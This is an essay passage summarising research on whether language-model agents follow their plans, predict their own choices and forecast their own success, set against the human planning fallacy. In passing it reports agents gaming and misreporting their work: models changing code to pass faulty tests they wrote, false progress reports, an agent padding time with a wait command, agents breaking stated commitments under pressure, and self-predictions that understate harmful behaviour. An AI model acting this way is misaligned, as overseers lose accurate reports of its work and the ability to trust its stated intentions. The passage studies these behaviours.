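Oota and colleagues used an automatic check to see whether agents that had a plan, but were not forced to follow it, carried out all its steps in order, with extra actions allowed in between. The agents did so in 12 to 68 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. They followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they followed 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 per cent of plans with six or seven. These figures are approximate because it is often unclear whether an action counts as a planned step. Two people who judged a sample of the runs agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the automatic check.

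Newer agents seem to do much better. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) followed agents that spent hours building browser games, making around a thousand model calls per game. A language model reviewed a sample of each agent's actions and judged whether they fitted its original plan. On the largest projects, GPT-6 Astra followed its plan throughout. The share of GPT-6.1 Sol's actions that fitted its plan fell from 100 per cent to 91 per cent in the last quarter of the work, but nearly all its unplanned actions still served the goal. Typically, they were for an addition that someone had approved after the agent wrote the plan.

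The two studies measure different things, however. An agent that skips three of its ten planned steps and carries out the other seven would fail Oota and colleagues' test, but it could score 100 per cent in *3D GameDev Arena* because each action it took would fit the plan. Following a plan doesn't guarantee a good result. On the largest projects, Kimi K3 kept to its plans more closely than GPT-6.1 Sol did, but players liked its games much less.

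Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test that reproduces the bug on easy repairs, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. Liu and colleagues also found a few bugs that each model could fix consistently only without the plan. With the plan, the models wrote faulty tests and then repeatedly changed the code to satisfy them. But two of the four models followed the plan significantly more closely when they succeeded than when they failed, while the other two showed no clear difference.

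Agents may depart from their plans in some cases because the plan loses influence as the context fills up with files and error messages. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs. The reminder gave the agent no information about what it was likely to do, so the improvement is evidence that keeping a plan in view helps, but it isn't evidence that forecasting does.

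### Can a model predict its own choices?

A model that predicts its own behaviour correctly may only know how AI models usually behave. To test whether it knows something about itself in particular, researchers compare its predictions with an outsider's predictions of the same behaviour.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own behaviour, such as what the second character of their response would be or whether they would choose the more profitable option. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same kind of examples about Llama. On new types of task, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35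 per cent.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then identifies the property of that answer they ask about. If so, the model predicts a short answer by producing it early. This resembles Moran's point that people normally learn what they are about to do by deciding. The method is much less promising for predicting a choice that comes after hours of work.

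For longer answers, the models failed to predict the length of their response or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Their predictions were no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Yet probes can predict length and some story choices from a model's internal states. The experiments used different models and questions, but together they suggest that a model can contain information about what it will write without being able to report it.

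Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer when a user asked if it was sure. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent. This kind of choice is closer to what a planner needs to know about itself than the second letter of a word is.

Later work disputes what the self-prediction advantage means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that found models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, but have no further advantage when predicting themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for special self-knowledge mixed.

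Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report more positive results in *Me, Myself, and π*, which tested models without training them to predict themselves. One task was to predict a particular word of the model's upcoming response, and another was to predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning in writing. On average across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were also closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were.

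GPT-5.2 seems to have forecast a later choice, since it predicted something other than its first inclination. Alternatively, being asked for a forecast may have helped it make a better choice immediately, rather than predict a later one. Naphade and colleagues examined the internals of a different model and found that asking for a forecast spread its attention more widely over the dilemma, which they think leads to a more careful analysis.

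Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested predictions about how often a model does something across many situations, such as giving in to a user who wrongly disputes its answer. They compared twelve model configurations on nine sets of tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked perfectly how the behaviour varied between situations, and 0 would mean that they didn't track it at all:

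| Information available | Who made the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other situations | Another model, as an outside analyst | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
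| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |

The models learned something from their own records, but an outsider learned more from the same records. The models' predictions about themselves also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own. Asking a model about itself, rather than about AI agents in general, mainly led it to predict less harmful behaviour. The largest models did no better, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

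These findings don't necessarily contradict the positive ones. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can have access to an answer it is about to give because the same computation produces that answer, while no single computation contains its behaviour across many situations. The reviewer's q is more like behaviour across many situations, because she estimates it from how she behaves on many Saturdays. A model in her position would probably get a better estimate from its logs than from its own prediction of what it will do.

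A confident statement of intent is no substitute for such a record. In every run in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents strongly committed to following their instructions, but under pressure they broke that commitment in 3 to 6 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The commitments were usually reliable, but because they were the same in every run, they couldn't be used to predict which ones the agents would break.

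### Testing whether an agent needs the forecast

Oota and colleagues changed how agents carried out their plans, and Blandfort and Pawar changed what models knew about themselves. Neither study tested how improving or removing an agent's self-forecast, while keeping its plan the same, affects its success on long tasks. Without such an experiment, we can't tell whether a planning agent needs its self-forecast.

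A coding agent would be a good subject. Suppose it can patch a working program for a guaranteed 6 points, or take the program apart and rebuild it, earning 10 if it finishes and 0 if it stops halfway. For each rebuild, researchers would give the agent the same written plan and the same world-model predictions of each step's effects in every run. In some runs they would add an accurate figure, taken from the agent's logs, for how often it carries out plans of that kind. In others they would add no figure, or one from a different agent's logs, to check that any effect depends on the figure's accuracy.

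Training the agent to predict itself would be a poor way to improve its forecast. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training also changes the behaviour the model is trying to predict, so the model partly learns to predict how it behaved before the training. Supplying the figure from outside avoids this problem, but the figure could still discourage the agent during the rebuild. The researchers should therefore delete the figure, and any reasoning about it, from the context once the agent has chosen. This is easy to do with an agent, whereas defenders of the crowding-out thesis had to imagine a person who forgets a bet as soon as she makes it.

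As in the experiment proposed for people, the researchers would also assign some rebuilds regardless of what the agent chose. They should check that each plan works when software enforces every step. Otherwise, a failure might result from a bad plan rather than from the agent abandoning it.

Suppose half the rebuilds have short plans, which the agent completes 90 per cent of the time, and half have long plans, which it completes 40 per cent of the time. An agent that assumes it will follow every plan always rebuilds, and earns

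0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5

An agent with accurate forecasts rebuilds when the plan is short and patches when it is long, and earns

0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.5

The forecast then adds 1 point per task. If agents without the figure also earned about 7.5, they might already be forecasting their own behaviour, or might only have learned that long rebuilds tend to go badly.

The researchers could then repeat the experiment with software that enforces the plan. If enforcement raised the completion rate to 90 per cent for long plans too, every rebuild would be worth 9, so the agent should rebuild each time, with or without a forecast.

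## Can agents forecast their own success?

A coding agent deciding whether to rebuild a program could make a success forecast by estimating how often similar rebuilds produce working code. It may not need to predict which step of its plan it would abandon. People and language-model agents both tend to make success forecasts that are too optimistic, though probably for partly different reasons.

### The planning fallacy

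In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy." A person commits it when she is confident that her project will go as planned, although she knows that most similar projects have run late.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gives an example from 1976, when Kahneman was helping to write a school curriculum in Israel. About a year into the project, he asked each team member to write down how long a complete draft would take. One member was an expert who knew of other teams like theirs, yet his estimate was similar to everyone else's. According to *The outside view*, when Kahneman asked him how those teams had done, he replied that about 40 per cent had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The team delivered the textbook after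 eight years, and nobody ever used it.

For his written estimate, the expert took the inside view, which means imagining the steps of this particular project. When Kahneman questioned him, he took the outside view, which means treating the project as one of a class and asking how the others turned out. Kahneman explains in McKinsey Quarterly that the inside view misleads because a plan can fail in many ways, most of them too unlikely to foresee. If a project faces 40 independent setbacks, each with a 2 per cent chance of stopping it, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45. Someone imagining the steps could reasonably leave out each setback, since it probably won't happen, and still end up far too confident.

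The outside view doesn't predict any particular action. The expert could put the risk of failure at 40 per cent without knowing whether his team would quarrel, lose interest or run out of money. Likewise, the reviewer gets a q of 0.5 from her record whether she never started the missing reviews or couldn't finish them. This makes the figure easy to obtain, but she can't tell from it whether a bet with a friend would help, because a bet can only make her start.

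### How wrong people's forecasts are

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked Canadian students when they would finish various tasks, then recorded when they did. The averages below leave out students who hadn't finished when the researchers stopped checking:

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Share finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
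| University work planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other tasks planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| University project planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| One-hour computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

The thesis writers also said when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible. Their average answer was 48.6 days, and fewer than half had finished by the date they gave. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did.

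The students believed their forecasts. On average, they were 74 per cent sure of finishing the coming week's university work on time, but only 37 per cent did. Telling some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference. When Buehler and colleagues asked another group to think aloud while predicting, 71 per cent of the group's remarks were about plans for the work and only 1 per cent about past problems.

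Remembering similar work did not help much by itself. Some students recalled when they usually finished such work before predicting when they would finish the computer assignment, and they were still too optimistic. Others also had to describe how this assignment could end up taking as long as usual. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. But individual forecasts were still wrong by about two days, as in the other groups, because some students had become too pessimistic.

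Forecasts based on a person's record can also be wrong. These students said they typically finished about a day before a deadline, but they finished this assignment several days early. Other students who predicted their finish times relied more on that record and, on average, expected them to finish 1.7 days later than they did.

### What agents predict before and after a task

An agent's forecasts of its own success should be well calibrated, meaning that tasks given a 70 per cent chance succeed about 70 per cent of the time. They should also discriminate well, giving higher chances to the tasks that succeed than to those that fail. An agent that succeeds at 22 per cent of its tasks and predicts 22 per cent for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts can't help it choose between tasks.

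*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* tested both qualities on 100 programming tasks that usually required changes to several files. For each task, one copy of a model wrote a solution and other copies estimated its chance of success. Some made their estimates before the solution was written, after reading the task and the existing code. Others reviewed the finished solution, with or without an instruction to look for bugs. None of them could run the code.

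| Model | Actual success | Forecast before the work | Estimate after review | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

To measure discrimination, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Forecasts made beforehand scored 62 per cent for GPT, 64 for Claude and 53 for Gemini, while estimates after an ordinary review scored 58, 55 and 51. The differences could be due to chance, but all three models scored lower after review. One possible explanation is that a plausible solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, the agent estimated a 45 per cent chance of success before the work because it would have to guess the name of a setting. After review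 it raised the estimate to 82 per cent because the logic "seems sound", but the solution failed.

In *Blind Spots*, models forecast their success at tasks done by typing commands into a computer, after reading only the task descriptions. On two sets of about 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points. Two small models overestimated theirs by more: Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. Each model's error was larger on the harder set, because its forecast fell by less than its success rate did. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B gave themselves an 88 per cent chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

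### What the error costs

Suppose that success is worth 100 and an attempt costs 40 whether or not it succeeds. With a forecast of 77 per cent, like Gemini's after review, an agent expects to gain

100 × 0.77 − 40 = 37

At the true rate of 22 per cent, the result is

100 × 0.22 − 40 = −18

The agent loses 18 per attempt on average, when it could have declined and lost nothing. The error affects its decision because the break-even chance of success, 40 per cent, lies between the forecast and the actual chance. The error wouldn't matter if an attempt cost 10, because the agent should then go ahead on either figure, or if it cost 80, because it should then decline on either.

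If the agent corrected its forecast to 22 per cent for every task, it would decline them all, avoiding the loss of 18 but earning nothing. To earn something, it must know which tasks it is more likely to complete. Suppose it has a 70 per cent chance of success on a quarter of the tasks and a 6 per cent chance on the rest, which averages 22 per cent. If it attempts only the easier quarter, it gains an average of 30 per attempt, or 7.5 per task offered.

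### Updating a forecast during the work

An agent learns more about a task as it works, but its forecasts of success don't necessarily improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ten models estimated their chances of success after every step of a set of software repairs. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they failed.

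The programming study found the opposite trend with a similar weakness. When copies of Claude Opus 4.5 judged unfinished work, their average estimate of the chance of success was 58 per cent a quarter of the way through, 37 per cent at halfway and 17 per cent at three-quarters, which was below the true success rate of 27 per cent. The fall in confidence did not help predict failure, since it was 46 points in attempts that succeeded and 38 in those that failed.

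In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that controlled a simulated person in a furnished home. Each model attempted 100 tasks, such as finding and eating bread, and the simulator sometimes interfered, for example by making the person drop something. Before starting, the models generally predicted near-complete success. Their forecasts became more accurate as they worked, but when they stopped, they still overestimated what they had achieved.

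Part of the problem was that the models misjudged what had just happened. One model saw an empty hand and reported that it had eaten the bread, which was lying in view on the floor. False reports of progress raised the models' confidence in the final outcome, though less than true reports did. The models kept the same forecast from one report to the next 87.5 per cent of the time, and most of these forecasts were of complete success. When they changed a forecast, it usually became more accurate.

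### Agents expect to take too long

Language-model agents tend to overestimate how long they will take to finish a task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take, then timed them on separate runs with no time limit. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes. The median run took 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Depending on the agent, 63 to 83 per cent of the forecasts were too long, and the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

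Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models overestimated how long they would take by a factor of four to seven across 68 tasks, predicting minutes for work that took seconds. Garikaparthi suggests that models have learned from their training data how long things take but have no experience of their own speed.

If an agent's costs rise with its running time, overestimating that time partly offsets overconfidence. Fable's forecasts averaged about 1.3 times the actual time, so it might put a cost of 40 at 52. With a 77 per cent forecast of success, it would still expect to gain 25 and would attempt the task. Sol's forecasts averaged about three times the actual time, so it might put the same cost at 120 and decline a task it was certain to complete. The two errors can therefore produce a sensible decision by accident, or replace one bad decision with another. Ofengenden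 and Andriushchenko measured time but not these decisions, so it is unknown how often either happens.

An agent can sometimes control what it can't forecast. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told Astra how long to work, it finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs. But in 14 of the 158 runs they could classify, it seemed to finish early and then ran a command to wait. A time estimate can be self-fulfilling in this way, like the beliefs in Joyce's account of deliberation, but an agent can't make a forecast of success come true by waiting.

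### How far the human comparison goes

The reasons that models give often sound like the inside view. In one example from the programming study, an agent put the chance of success at 72 per cent, but the solution failed. The reasons it gave were that the problem was clear and the solution followed patterns already in the code. It didn't mention how often such solutions fail. Still, a model's written reasons may not be the basis for its estimate.

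The comparison is also weaker because Buehler and colleagues mostly studied lateness, while the agent studies measure failure. Among students whose work for the coming week had an outside deadline, 81 per cent met it, but only 39 per cent finished by the time they had predicted. They misjudged when they would finish rather than whether they could do the work. They were also partly forecasting their own later choices, like the gym members who expected to exercise more than they did, whereas language-model agents can fail simply because a task is too hard for them.

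People also tend to have a record of how past tasks went, but explain it away. The students blamed their past delays on temporary causes. An agent often starts a task with no such record, but this doesn't fully explain its overconfidence, because models given a record of their own failures remained too confident.

Agents also don't show a consistent preference for their own work. In a small test, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own solutions a 74 per cent chance of success on average and Gemini's 51 per cent, while Gemini gave its own 72 per cent and GPT's 91 per cent. Gemini's estimates were even more optimistic for another model's work than for its own, whereas people seem to be optimistic mainly about themselves.

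### What improves the forecasts

Asking an agent to look for bugs made its estimates more accurate, as the table shows. But it lowered GPT's estimates by almost the same amount for good and bad solutions, so GPT became more pessimistic without getting better at spotting failures. Describing a delay had a similar effect on the students. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for bad solutions, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

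An easier remedy is to correct the forecasts afterwards. If an agent succeeds only 30 per cent of the time when it predicts 80 per cent, a program can replace each 80 with 30. This applies the outside view to the agent's own forecasts. For GPT, a correction of this kind almost eliminated the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. Yang and colleagues reduced calibration error for all eight of their models in the same way. But for one type of judgement, Gemini's corrected figures were all very close to its average accuracy, so they were almost no help in deciding which judgements to trust.

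Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its confidence at every step of a text-based household game. After each attempt, the model earned a reward for each step of

1 − (c − Y)²

where c is its stated confidence, and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This rewards honesty. If the true chance is 0.2, saying 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, and saying 0.8 earns 0.48.

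Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. The model also became better at recognising from its first step which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. In a second game, its early forecasts also became better at telling which attempts at the same task would succeed.

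### Do better forecasts lead to better decisions?

Learning that success is rare can be enough to improve a decision. In a check of 64 tasks, Hathidara's untrained model always put its chances at exactly 50 per cent at the first step, although it succeeded at only about 20 per cent of tasks. If success were worth 100 and an attempt cost 40, it would attempt everything and lose an average of 20 per attempt. But training did not help it choose which half of the tasks to attempt, which depends only on how it ranks them. Success in the half it was most confident about was 36 per cent before training and 35 or 36 per cent afterwards.

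*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* tested decisions directly by offering models nine programming jobs in a row. A model could decline a job or accept it, gaining a dollar if it succeeded and losing one if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. On average, a model would therefore earn nothing by accepting every job, and 50 cents per offer by accepting only the ones it could do.

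The models' choices were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated, but those chances were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and made almost no profit. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. It seems to have earned more by becoming more cautious, using what it could already tell about the tasks, without forecasting much better.

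Deciding when to stop is different because the agent can't recover what it has already spent. Suppose the cost of 40 builds up evenly. Three-quarters of the way through, the agent has 10 left to spend, so it should continue if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. At Claude Opus 4.5's true rate of 27 per cent, continuing gains 27 − 10 = 17 on average. An agent that stopped because its confidence had fallen below the original 40 per cent would lose that gain. Claude's confidence also fell at least as much in good attempts as in bad ones, so stopping whenever it fell sharply would abandon many of the good ones.

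Even a poorly calibrated forecast may help an agent decide when to ask for help. Yang and colleagues had models report, after each task, what they had achieved and how confident they were. A correct report had higher confidence than an incorrect one 69 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Someone who can check only some of the reports should therefore start with those given the lowest confidence.

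To decide beforehand whether to hand over a task, an agent needs to know its actual chance of success. Suppose success is worth 100, an attempt costs the agent 40, and a stronger model would certainly succeed but charges 70. Handing over the task then gains 30. An agent that forecasts a 77 per cent chance of success expects to gain 37 by trying the task itself, so it keeps the task. If its true success rate is 22 per cent, it loses 18 on average when it could have gained 30.

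Even an accurate forecast wouldn't show what kind of help the agent needs, because software that enforces its plans can help only if the agent fails by abandoning them.
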